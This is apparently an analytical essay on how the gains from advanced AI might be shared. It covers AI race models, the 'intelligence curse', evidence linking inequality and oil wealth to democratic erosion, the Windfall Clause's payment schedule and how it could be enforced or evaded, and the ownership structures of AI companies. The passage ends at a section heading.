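The United States made a more direct trade with North Korea in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, but the reactors were years behind schedule when the deal collapsed over accusations of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The benefits delayed North Korea's weapons program but did not remove its reasons for wanting a bomb. A similar delay could be valuable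 in a race to AGI.

### When sharing makes a race more dangerous

Sharing money and sharing technology have different effects on a race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology could build trust and so reduce enmity. But in their model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, safety is 0.5. If shared technology cuts enmity to 0.5 but also cuts the lead to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing can encourage a state that had no chance of winning to start racing.

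Sharing advanced AI might also help people outside the race do harm, such as a government spying on its citizens or a terrorist group designing a biological weapon. A developer cannot take back a model once anyone can download it. Remote access is safer because the supplier can monitor use and cut off a customer.

Sharing safety methods carries less risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a Cold War precedent. The United States shared information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. A country benefits when its rival's weapons are harder to misuse, and it would also benefit if its rival's AI were easier to control. Some safety methods could also make AI more useful and help a rival catch up, so a government would have to judge each one separately.

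### Who has to receive a share

Sharing slows a race only if the money goes to people who could win the race, so a race can slow down and still end very unequally. In Case A, investors in the two leading companies could swap shares until each group owned half of both. Neither group would then care which company won, and everyone else would still get $30,000. In Case B, nobody has a financial reason to race if they know in advance that everyone will get $20,000 whoever wins.

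In Case C, suppose a rival government cares only about its citizens' incomes and treats a disaster as an income of zero. Its enmity is 0.99, because losing means $12,000 per person and winning means $1.77 million. The $30,000 floor lowers this only to 0.98. To get below the 0.89 in the worked example, everyone outside the rich nation would need an income of about $71,000, which would cost the rich nation $565 trillion a year. Paying only a rival country of 1.4 billion people would achieve the same reduction for about $197 trillion. A government that shared only to slow the race would choose this option, leaving the other 8.1 billion people at $12,000.

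A rival government that cared about its people's wellbeing would have much less reason to race. Schmidt and Juijn estimate that life at $12,000 a year rates about 2.2 points lower than life at $1.77 million. If the richer life rates 8 and a disaster rates 0, enmity (the loss from losing the race as a share of the loss from a disaster) is only 0.27, and the government does better by staying careful even if the other country cuts corners.

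## Whether sharing protects democracy, and whether fairness matters without that

A company or government that shares its gains only to slow a race has no reason to share them with people who could never win it, and that includes most citizens. Until now, citizens have had another kind of leverage over states and companies, which needed them to work, pay taxes and fight.

### Why rulers look after people they need

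In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could end powerful organisations' dependence on ordinary people. On their account, these organisations look after people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and can help to remove a leader by voting or revolting. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes grows richer when they become more productive, so it has a selfish reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. Educated people with secure property are then better able to demand more.

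The essays take their title from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with valuable oil or minerals to end up poorer and worse governed than their resources would suggest. A ruler who sells oil needs wells, pipelines and a port, and can neglect everyone who does not work on them. If AI did nearly all the work, any government could be in the same position. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would treat a general shift towards budgets like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's as a sign that the curse had begun.

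*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that the curse from AI will be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. The paper also compares AI with earlier changes in weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot riders could carry it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron later armed whole infantry armies, and economic inequality fell. Cheap autonomous drones could return military power to a small group.

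Drago and Laine accept that incentives alone do not determine what happens, because cultures and institutions change slowly. They give less weight to the hope that AI will make everyone so rich that the problem disappears, arguing that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit.

### Supporting people whose work nobody needs

Developed countries already spend heavily on people whose labour the market values little, including the disabled, the destitute and above all the elderly. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, use this to argue that the pessimism may be too fatalistic. They describe taxation as a standoff among the rich. If one rich person evades tax, the others' taxes fund the courts that force that person to pay, and the others keep paying because they would face the same punishment. This arrangement does not depend on the recipients being useful.

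The elderly are a weaker example than they seem. Pensioners vote, most of them used to work, and the workers who support them expect to grow old. The owners in Case A have no such reason to imagine themselves living on $30,000. People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better example, since many never work and they are too few to win elections alone. But a small group is cheap to support, while the floor in Case A takes 30 percent of world income. Today's welfare states show that transfers can continue when recipients are not economically useful, where votes count and taxpayers accept the cost. They are weaker evidence about a society in which a million people pay for everyone else.

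Power can also come from the ability to disrupt. Pensioners who block a motorway have some bargaining power even if no employer wants them. Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because cities and literacy made large strikes easier. As an example of what might replace the strike, they imagine giving each citizen some machines with a "kill switch" that lets the owner shut them down. They acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be very dangerous.

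Drago and Laine doubt that disruption would work for long, because a state with advanced AI could spot nearly every threat early. They could be right about the long run, but disruption could still work during the transition, when factories and power plants would depend on people who could refuse to run them. Citizens would have less bargaining power afterwards.

### What inequality does to existing democracies

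Political scientists call it democratic erosion when elected leaders weaken the courts, newspapers and elections that could restrain them. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, looked for it in 92 countries between 1995 and 2020. They counted a country as eroding when experts' ratings declined both for the checks on its leader from courts and legislatures and for those from voters and civil society. They found 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries, averaging nine years each.

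Their simplest model uses only a country's income Gini after taxes and transfers, on a scale from 0 to 100, to predict whether it is eroding in a given year:

ln(odds of erosion) = 0.067 × Gini − 4.934.

Each extra point on the Gini index raises the odds of democratic erosion by about 7 percent. The predicted risk is 4 percent for Sweden, which has a Gini of 26.4, and 8.4 percent for the United States, which has a Gini of 38.4. For South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, it is 31 percent.

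Case A's Gini of 70 would give a risk of 44 percent, but that figure is for the whole world, and no country in the data is that unequal. Every country in Case C has a Gini of 0, so the formula gives each a risk below 1 percent, even though the rich nation could dictate to all the others.

The link holds in more than 100 versions of the model. It also holds when Rau and Stokes compare each country with itself at other times, which rules out explanations based on lasting differences between countries. Old democracies were no safer than young ones. Inequality seems to erode democracy partly by polarising voters, who then forgive their own side's leaders for breaking the rules. But inequality still predicted erosion after Rau and Stokes accounted for polarisation, and in *Reply to Fiscella* (2025) they agree that the mechanisms need more research.

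*Economics and/or politics?* (2025), a post on the blog Just the Social Facts, objects that the analysis left out whether a country has a presidential or parliamentary government. Latin American countries tend to be both unequal and presidential, so this could explain part of the difference between countries. It explains less of the link within countries, because few of them switch systems. Stats and Society's *Does inequality undermine democracy?* objects more generally that the finding is "purely correlational". It reports similar tests on several measures of inequality and democracy, which gave mixed results and tiny effects once each country was compared with itself.

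Knutsen (2015), in *Reinvestigating the Reciprocal Relationship between Democracy and Income Inequality*, tried to separate cause from effect with models that allow influence to run both ways. He found very little evidence that inequality affects how democratic a country is or whether its democracy survives. His main measure of inequality was the share of manufacturing income that goes to wages, which is close to the share that full automation would push towards zero. Democracy seemed to raise this share, which suggests that its effect on wages is more reliable than the reverse. His data cover up to 163 countries from 1963 to 2008, however, and Rau and Stokes found that democratic erosion became more common over time, so the two studies partly describe different dangers.

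Other results are mixed. Ansell and Samuels (2018) found no effect of inequality on the quality of democracy, perhaps because democracy often serves the rich well enough. Stats and Society quotes a working paper by Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon (2025), *Inequality, income, and democracy in perspective*, as finding "no discernible net effect". But Schechtl (2025) compared the 50 American states and found that democracy scores fell where wealth became more concentrated. The states share one federal system, which removes some other explanations, but a third factor could still have caused both changes.

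Douwenga, van Ham and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is enough?*, studied public support for democracy between 1990 and 2022. Support was lower in a country when its income inequality was higher, but the effect was no stronger at higher levels of inequality. This gives no sign of a tipping point that would make Case A far more dangerous than today's unequal countries, though Case A lies well outside what they could observe.

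In *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, Schmidt and Juijn argue more broadly that inequality weakens the institutions a society needs to survive large dangers. Rich people can gain control of laws and agencies, trust can fall, and politics can become more hostile. One study they cite found a correlation of up to 0.95 between income inequality in the United States and polarisation in the House of Representatives. They warn that polarisation may be partly causing inequality, and they call their argument about the distant future somewhat speculative. They also consider the objection that a wealthy elite might plan further ahead than voters do. They reply that if the elite planned badly and nobody could check its power any longer, the mistake would be hard to reverse.

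Inequality probably adds somewhat to the risk of democratic erosion, but the evidence is weaker than Rau and Stokes's summary suggests. Even a firm result would not test Drago and Laine's intelligence-curse argument, because these studies concern angry or divided voters who elect a leader who then weakens democracy, while Drago and Laine fear rulers who no longer need to care what voters think.

### Oil states as a comparison

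Oil provides a closer test, because it gives a government money that does not depend on its citizens' work. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reviews the research and reports that, among the 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or when they later became independent, none with a high oil income had successfully become democratic. An analysis pooling 246 estimates from 29 studies also concluded that oil reduces democracy. The most reliable finding is that oil helps existing dictatorships last, and there is less evidence that it destroys democracies.

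Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The big oil change* (2014) that this might be true before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. In the 1970s, many governments seized oil profits that foreign companies had collected. Lall later re-analysed the data with a method for filling in missing figures and sided with Ross and Andersen.

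The most convincing study design follows countries as their oil money declines. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, examined 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, democracy scores followed the group's general trend. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than that trend would predict, and about 13 points higher in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell by roughly 10 percent of national income within ten years, and protests for democracy became more common.

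The date of a peak depends partly on geology and is hard for leaders to predict, so this is better evidence of cause than comparing rich and poor oil states. Some other event could still have coincided with the peaks, and Andersen and colleagues are cautious about calling the link causal. Even after the peak, the oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

How much of this applies to AI depends first on who collects the profits. Oil became a political problem when governments took the revenue, but private companies currently earn most of the money from AI. If governments tax those companies heavily, the governments will resemble the oil states of the 1980s. If they don't, the companies will keep the money, and the oil studies will be little help in predicting what follows. There is also no reason to expect AI production to peak, so the correction that Andersen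 and colleagues found might never come.

The history of oil-rich countries offers some reassurance for countries that are already democratic. *The Intelligence Curse* describes how Norway, a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, built a public fund worth $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway's government still depends on its people to do most of the country's work. The oil record also suggests that if an autocracy led in AI, the new revenue would help its rulers stay in power.

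### Calming people and giving them power

Sharing can calm people who might otherwise revolt, and it can give them a lasting say in what happens. These effects are easy to confuse because both make a society look stable, but oil states show that sharing can calm people without giving them a say. Andersen and colleagues describe rulers who use oil money to keep taxes low and public spending high, which weakens the demand for democracy. Generous sharing then helps these rulers keep power.

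Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Under Sultan Qaboos, the number of Omani children who died young fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced, arguing that rulers who fear a revolt build a welfare state and others keep the money. Omanis were far better off, but the sultan still decided what they received.

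A model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which Knutsen summarises, explains why people might want more than payments. When a revolt threatens, the rich can promise to share, but everyone knows they can break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise more credible, because they can use their votes to defend it. Suppose rulers pay $30,000 only in years when people could overthrow them, which is one year in five. The average payment is then $6,000 a year, half of what the poorer group gets in Case C. If automated policing made revolt impossible, the payments would stop.

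Cash gives people some power. Someone who isn't afraid of going hungry can join a protest or refuse a powerful patron, and can save to buy shares. But in Case A, if everyone on the floor saved a tenth of their income, they would invest $30 trillion a year, while the owners would invest $630 trillion if they saved nine tenths of theirs. Everyone else would then acquire less than 5 percent of the new machines. The owners could also spend 1 percent of their income, or $7 trillion a year, on politics. To match that, billions of other people would have to give up 2.3 percent of their income and agree on how to spend it.

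Under a basic income, citizens control the machines only by voting for the people who tax and regulate the machines' owners. Trammell and Ho place other schemes, such as public funds and personal shareholdings, higher on a scale of control. An assessor can judge any of these schemes by asking what people could do if the payments stopped. The scheme has spread some power if they could halt production or win an election that everyone would respect, but if they could only complain, it has kept them calm without giving them power.

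More equal incomes can also accompany a loss of democracy. Incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, both of whom weakened checks on their own power, according to Rau and Stokes.

### If Case A could never break down

Suppose Case A came with a perfect guarantee that the floor never falls, no one riots and no one seizes power. Sharing more would no longer help to keep the peace, but someone who cares about fairness because of its other effects could still object that an extra $1,000 would do more for a person on the floor than for an owner. People could also object that they had no say, though whether they did depends on how the guarantee works. Susan Stokes told the Kellogg Institute that inequality "isn't by itself undemocratic", since a very unequal country can hold free and fair elections. Residents of Case A govern themselves if they vote for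 the floor every four years and could vote to raise it, but not if an AI system enforces the floor and ignores elections. Drago and Laine would object to the AI-enforced version because they want ordinary people to control their own future.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), gives six reasons to object to inequality, few of which depend on unrest. The table shows how they apply to Case A, which is permanently stable.

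| Reason to object | Does it still apply? |
|---|---|
| Differences in status humiliate people | Probably only a little, since almost everyone has the same income |
| The rich control other people's lives | Yes, if owners can decide where people live or what news they get |
| Children lack equal opportunity | Yes, because no child on the floor can expect to become an owner |
| Money makes politics unfair | Yes, unless the law keeps the owners' money out of elections |
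| The government fails to show equal concern for everyone | Only if it serves the owners better, for example with medical care |
| Unfair economic rules produced the gap | Yes, unless someone can justify the rules to the people on the floor |

The first four reasons concern how a gap affects relations between people, and a government could in principle prevent each of those effects without changing incomes. The last reason concerns the source of the gap, so no guarantee about the future can remove it. Defenders of large rewards usually say that the rewards encourage work that benefits everyone, but an owner whose AI systems make all the decisions does no such work. To defend that owner's rewards, they would have to show that changing the rules would violate an important freedom or shrink the economy enough to hurt the people on the income floor.

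Temkin thinks undeserved gaps are bad in themselves, so he would go further than Scanlon. He would see something wrong in the stable Case A even if the owners had no influence over anyone. Frankfurt, though, would not object if $30,000 were enough.

### Buying off the powerful

Fairness and stability can also conflict. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire and paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending. The enslaved people got nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners, largely unpaid, until 1838. The payment helped get abolition through a Parliament in which slave owners had many allies, but it also rewarded the people who had done the wrong.

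AI owners who controlled the security systems could demand a similar bargain. Suppose they offer to guarantee the $30,000 floor if everyone else stops asking for more, but a political movement wants $50,000, which would still leave each owner about $500 million a year. If the movement refuses the offer, it has a 75 percent chance of winning the higher floor. There is a 25 percent chance that the owners resist and leave everyone else with $5,000, roughly what people would get if a tiny group took 95 percent of income. Refusing gives an average income of $38,750, which is more than $30,000. But if we use the logarithm of income, refusing is only as good as a certain $28,100, so accepting is slightly better. On that measure, the movement should refuse only if the risk is below about 22 percent.

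Someone who cares only about stability would accept the offer and call the result a success. Someone who values fairness for itself might accept it too, but as a truce with people who had the power to make threats. The first might be happy to make the agreement permanent, while the second would want an expiry date and a way to reopen it.

The terms also determine who has power afterwards. British slave owners took money and gave up their legal power over other people. A bargain that left AI owners rich but transferred the security systems to an elected government would follow that pattern, and a later generation could vote for a fairer division. If the owners instead offered a floor of $40,000 in return for ending elections, people would have more money than in Case A but no peaceful way to defend it.

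## Checking a promise to share extreme profits

A movement that starts bargaining with AI owners after they control the security systems has little to offer them. The Windfall Clause would settle the terms earlier, before any company has extreme profits to protect. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a binding contract under which a company starts paying once its yearly profits pass a set fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They offer the details as a starting point and say they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

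### Why the promise has to come early

A promise costs little when the company making it will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it earned that much, its promise would oblige it to give away $488 billion a year. They discount future payments by 10 percent a year, roughly what internet software companies pay for capital, and calculate a present cost of about $650 million. By comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million that year.

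By the same method, the present cost would be much higher for a company close to its goal, at about $1.4 trillion if it had a 50 percent chance of owing that sum every year, starting five years from now. A company is therefore most willing to sign while nobody knows who will win.

This also affects which companies sign. Some might worry that a company that signs will seem to be boasting about how large it will become. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that managers have a duty to shareholders, so their willingness to sign suggests they think a windfall is unlikely. If so, the companies most likely to owe money have the strongest reason to refuse to sign.

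### How the schedule works

The clause measures a company's yearly profit before income tax, including its subsidiaries' profits, as a percentage of gross world product. A body such as the World Bank would supply the gross world product figure. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a percentage because a fixed sum that looks enormous today could look modest after rapid growth.

Like an income tax, the schedule applies each rate only to the profit within its bracket. The table shows the calculation for a company whose profit is 2 percent of world output. That is $2.48 trillion, based on the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 forecast of about $124 trillion for world output in 2026.

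| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Company's profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 percent | $124 billion | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent | $1,116 billion | $11 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent | $1,240 billion | $248 billion |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,480 billion | $259 billion |

The company gives away about 10.5 percent of its profit. Split equally, that would be about $31 a year for each of the world's 8.3 billion people.

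No company earns that much today. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, reported net income of $65.3 billion for its latest quarter, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), a report by the news agency Xinhua. Four such quarters would come to $261 billion, or 0.21 percent of world output. Nvidia would owe 1 percent of the $137 billion above the threshold, or about $1.4 billion. Net income is what remains after tax, so the true bill would be higher, perhaps $1.9 billion if tax took a sixth of the profit. Nvidia would stay in the 1 percent bracket for any estimate of world output between $26 trillion and $261 trillion, and its profits would have to grow nearly fivefold to reach the 20 percent rate. Still, when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, they estimated that only the oil producer Saudi Aramco would owe anything.

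In Case A, the payment depends on how many companies earn the owners' income. Suppose the owners' $700 trillion is all company profit, and every company has signed.

| Companies earning the $700 trillion | Total payment | Extra yearly income for each other person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $318 trillion | $31,800 |
| 10 of equal size | $121 trillion | $12,100 |
| 100 of equal size | $6 trillion | $600 |
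| 1,000 of equal size | $0 | $0 |

The same million people could own all the companies in every row. The payment depends on how concentrated profits are among companies, but the unfairness in Case A comes from concentrated ownership, so breaking up a monopoly could eliminate the payment without making anyone less rich. Case B has no fortunes to share. In Case C, a single company would have to earn about 41 percent of world output for its payment to raise everyone outside the rich nation to $30,000, even if they received all of it.

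### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients of the money. One is a fund, run by experts in fields such as public health, that would pay for whatever projects improve welfare most. Another is a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third is teams applying AI to the United Nations' development goals, supervised by a board of governments, companies, experts and elected representatives.

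They doubt that cash alone would be the best use of the money, because GiveWell, which evaluates charities, rates malaria prevention and deworming as better value than cash grants. That comparison applies to a world with extreme poverty. In Case A, where a floor already covers basic needs, cash or shares might be more useful, and people could decide how to use them.

Any body that hands out hundreds of billions of dollars will attract people who want to control it. A government could put pressure on a fund within its borders, and the company could fill the board with friends. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring several managers to approve each grant, recruiting them from different countries, and limiting how much one nation can receive. They also borrow legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal to give an outside party a contractual right to sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds.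 An assessor should check whether anyone outside the company has such a right. If grants cluster in the company's home country or main markets, or managers don't explain their choices, someone has probably gained control of the body.

Profit sharing can also fail because the recipient refuses the money. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Nobody consulted the Congolese, which is one reason for giving the intended beneficiaries a legal claim of their own.

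### Why American law probably allows it

Company directors owe a duty to shareholders, so a shareholder could object that the directors had no right to promise away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large American corporations are incorporated. Its courts mostly defer to directors' business judgment and allow donations of a "reasonable" size. As a guide to what is reasonable, they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10 percent of taxable income.

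A payment under the clause could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signed. They compare it with the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay in 2005, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth. Directors can also point to benefits for the company, such as easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation.

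Shareholders would normally have three years from signing to sue, so a challenge brought only after the profits arrived would probably fail. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party such as the recipient fund. These are sensible readings of existing cases, but no court has ruled on a contract like this. The legal case for the promise also weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, because directors could no longer say that the promise cost little when they made it.

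### Profits that end up elsewhere

A signatory could move its profits to a sister company that never signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the parent company sign and count the profits of every subsidiary worldwide. A signatory could also sell its AI systems to an outsider, but they answer that the sale price would itself count as profit. If the systems are worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two thirds of that, shareholders gain nothing by selling for less, because the clause takes its share of the price too.

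This reply works when both sides know what the systems are worth. A company that sells or licenses its technology a year before a breakthrough might receive a modest sum, and the buyer would collect the windfall. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of the clause under English law, treats such a sale as a plausible way to avoid the obligation. Warning signs would include a new parent company in another country, exclusive licences to firms with the same investors, and reported profits that fall while sales of the company's AI keep growing.

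### Gains that never become profit

Owners can also grow rich while their company reports little profit. If the company in the table spent another $1 trillion on research, its reported profit would fall by $1 trillion and its payment by $200 billion, while the research might make its shares more valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the schedule so that a company always keeps at least half of any extra profit. This removes any reason to waste money, but a company can still have reason to reinvest its profit to lower its payment.

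They suggest basing the payment on the company's stock market value instead, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit. An assessor can compare what shareholders gained from dividends and rising share prices with the profit counted under the clause.

Some gains go to people outside the company. If competition keeps AI cheap, buyers get most of the benefit and the clause pays nothing, which is good for people who can afford to buy AI. But the gains may instead go to chip makers, power companies or landowners who have not signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed the clause for one unlikely situation and that other policies have to cover the rest.

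### Whether a court would make the company pay

An English court usually responds to a broken contract by awarding damages. These cover only losses that both sides could foresee as "not unlikely" when they signed, and exclude losses the court considers speculative. If a company promised to share extreme profits but sold its technology early, a judge who doubted that any company could earn 1 percent of world output might therefore award the recipient fund very little.

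The fund would prefer a court order making the company pay what it promised. But according to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a court may refuse such an order if it thinks damages are enough, if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent buyer.

Breaking the promise could therefore be cheaper than keeping it. The company in the table owes $259 billion. If it refuses to pay, spends $5 billion on lawyers, and expects a 40 percent chance that a court will make it pay in full, its expected cost is about $109 billion. On money alone, it should pay up only if it thinks its chance of losing in court is above 98 percent. Damage to its reputation would raise the cost of refusing, though perhaps not enough to make paying the better choice.

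The law student suggests having a panel of experts set the damages, but a company would try to appoint sceptics to the panel. The student also suggests stating in the contract that both sides consider a windfall a real possibility, though a court might strike out the statement as a disguised penalty. A promise of shares could be easier to enforce, because English courts treat some shares as unique and may order a company to hand them over.

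The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made a related objection in 2020. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagines a company with yearly profits of $11 trillion and argues that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause for one year. Under the schedule above, it would owe about $2 trillion, which is still far more to spend on finding loopholes than the perhaps $10 million spent on drafting the contract. Leike compares this with the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's spent millions suing two campaigners who had about £30,000. He doubts that courts have ever handled a much more unequal contest. One reader replied that extra spending on lawyers has diminishing returns, since the outcome also depends on the judge and the evidence.

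O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company earning a windfall would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten officials. They propose making the company pay the recipients' legal costs, giving recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court, and letting them own part of the company. Ownership is the most promising, because a fund that already holds shares in the company does not need to win a lawsuit to get them.

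### Why a company might refuse to sign

Companies might sign the clause for goodwill, and because they fear heavier taxes or nationalisation if they keep all their profits. But a company that signs alone may lose investors to rivals that haven't signed, which is why the race model of Bova and colleagues requires every competitor to sign. In a comment under *FHI Report*, a forum post introducing the clause, a former equity analyst gives the example of a project that returns 20 percent a year. After a 25 percent tax and a 50 percent payment under the clause, only 5 percent might remain, too little to attract most investors. The example is extreme because the 50 percent rate applies only to profits above 10 percent of world output.

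O'Keefe and colleagues suggested paying recipients in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on profits. The analyst objected that if the clause did not apply to new shares, founders could escape it by issuing more. With 80 original shares and 10 new ones, the top rate falls from 50 to 44 percent, and after enough rounds of fundraising it falls to almost nothing. O'Keefe replied that the company could instead create a special class of shares when it signs and place them in a trust.

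### Spreading ownership and access beforehand

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, and Sam Manning, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the clause would act too late. Their paper for the Collective Intelligence Project, *Predistribution over Redistribution*, cites the American telephone monopoly, the Bell System, which had revenue of about 0.4 percent of world output at its peak in the 1970s and was broken up by the government. They expect governments to split, regulate or nationalise a company long before its profits reached 1 percent of world output. If governments did not, the company might be strong enough to ignore the contract.

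They also understate how much the clause would collect. They write that a company with profits equal to 10 percent of world output would give away about 1.81 percent of those profits, but 1.81 percent is the payment as a share of world output. The payment is about 18 percent of profits. Their objection about timing doesn't depend on this figure.

In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning prefer "predistribution", which means giving people income-earning assets, skills and access to technology before inequality grows. They suggest that governments sell AI bonds to citizens, and that companies hand over shares in return for the publicly funded research they used. Developers could charge less in poorer regions, and international funds could pay for electricity, internet connections and computing power. Huang and Manning argue that people who own assets would participate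 in the economy rather than depend on payments that could be cut.

Their main historical example is the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for American veterans' education and helped them buy homes and start businesses. It helped millions of families build wealth, although local officials and banks shut many Black veterans out. But the veterans entered an economy that needed workers. Training people to use AI would help them much less if AI could soon do the work alone. Shares would still pay people, but only in proportion to the number they held. To fund the $30,000 floor in Case A from ownership alone, everyone outside the million owners would together need about 30 percent of the world's income-earning assets. The poorest half of humanity now has about 2 percent of the world's wealth.

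O'Keefe and colleagues fairly object that early sharing costs companies more than a promise that will probably never come due, so fewer companies will agree to it. Huang and Manning accept that some later redistribution may still be necessary, and a company could both share early and promise to share later.

### What has become of the idea

No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, but the idea led to the creation of the Windfall Trust. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, which introduces a talk by the trust's founding researcher, Anna Yelizarova, describes a body that would hold the money on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people. It lists a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, the perpetual endowment of Islamic law, among the legal forms considered.

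The Trust now works mainly with governments. Bloomberg CityLab's profile of its chief executive, *Adrian Brown*, describes his job as helping governments and institutions prepare for the economic disruption that advanced AI may cause. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents possible responses for policymakers, from retraining workers to universal basic capital. Yelizarova still argues for a worldwide dividend in *The Missing Institution*. Governments can compel companies to pay, which a voluntary clause cannot, but they mostly spend the proceeds on their own citizens.

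Anthropic has made a different kind of promise. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The fund would be part of the company. Anthropic ruled out lobbying and political donations but said little about who would receive the money. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but found it hard to discuss because it was "all so abstract".

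A 5 percent stake has value at any level of profit, while the clause pays nothing until profits pass 0.1 percent of world output. Ignoring tax, and assuming the fund keeps its full 5 percent, the stake is worth more than the clause until yearly profits reach about 1.3 percent of world output, or $1.6 trillion. If profits reached 10 percent of world output, the clause would take 18 percent of them, compared with the fund's 5 percent. The stake is therefore worth more in the futures that now look likely, but much less in the extreme ones that led O'Keefe and colleagues to propose the clause.

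## Checking ownership and control at AI companies

Anthropic's pledge of 5 percent of its shares will help people outside the company only if whoever controls the fund spends the money on them. OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity likewise depends on who controls OpenAI. Both companies have unusual and complicated legal structures, but four questions cover most of what matters for fairness: who gets the money, who can change the rules, who can sue, and what happened when a promise became expensive to keep.

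### What the questions test

An ordinary share carries a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can issue shares that carry only one of these. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic but have no vote on general matters. The company's seven founders hold a share that carries most of those votes but no claim on profits. A charity may therefore control a company but receive little money from it, or own a quarter of a company and be unable to decide anything.

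Any promise in a company's charter, the legal document that sets out its purpose and classes of shares, lasts only until the people who can amend the charter decide to drop it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that must balance their shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people they affect. Delaware law, which governs both, doesn't set how much weight each interest must get, so a board that gave the public 1 percent of profits and one that gave 50 percent could both claim to have balanced them. Since 2020, a board and shareholders with a simple majority of votes have usually been able to remove the public purpose.

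Under the same law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. They must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. People the company has promised to benefit, such as a textile worker in Bangladesh, cannot sue on that basis.

Public benefit corporation status gives directors more freedom. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points to Elon Musk's very high offer for Twitter, which its directors could hardly have refused even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests against the price. But the status doesn't require directors to put the public first. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, who expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly".

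### The profit cap that OpenAI gave up

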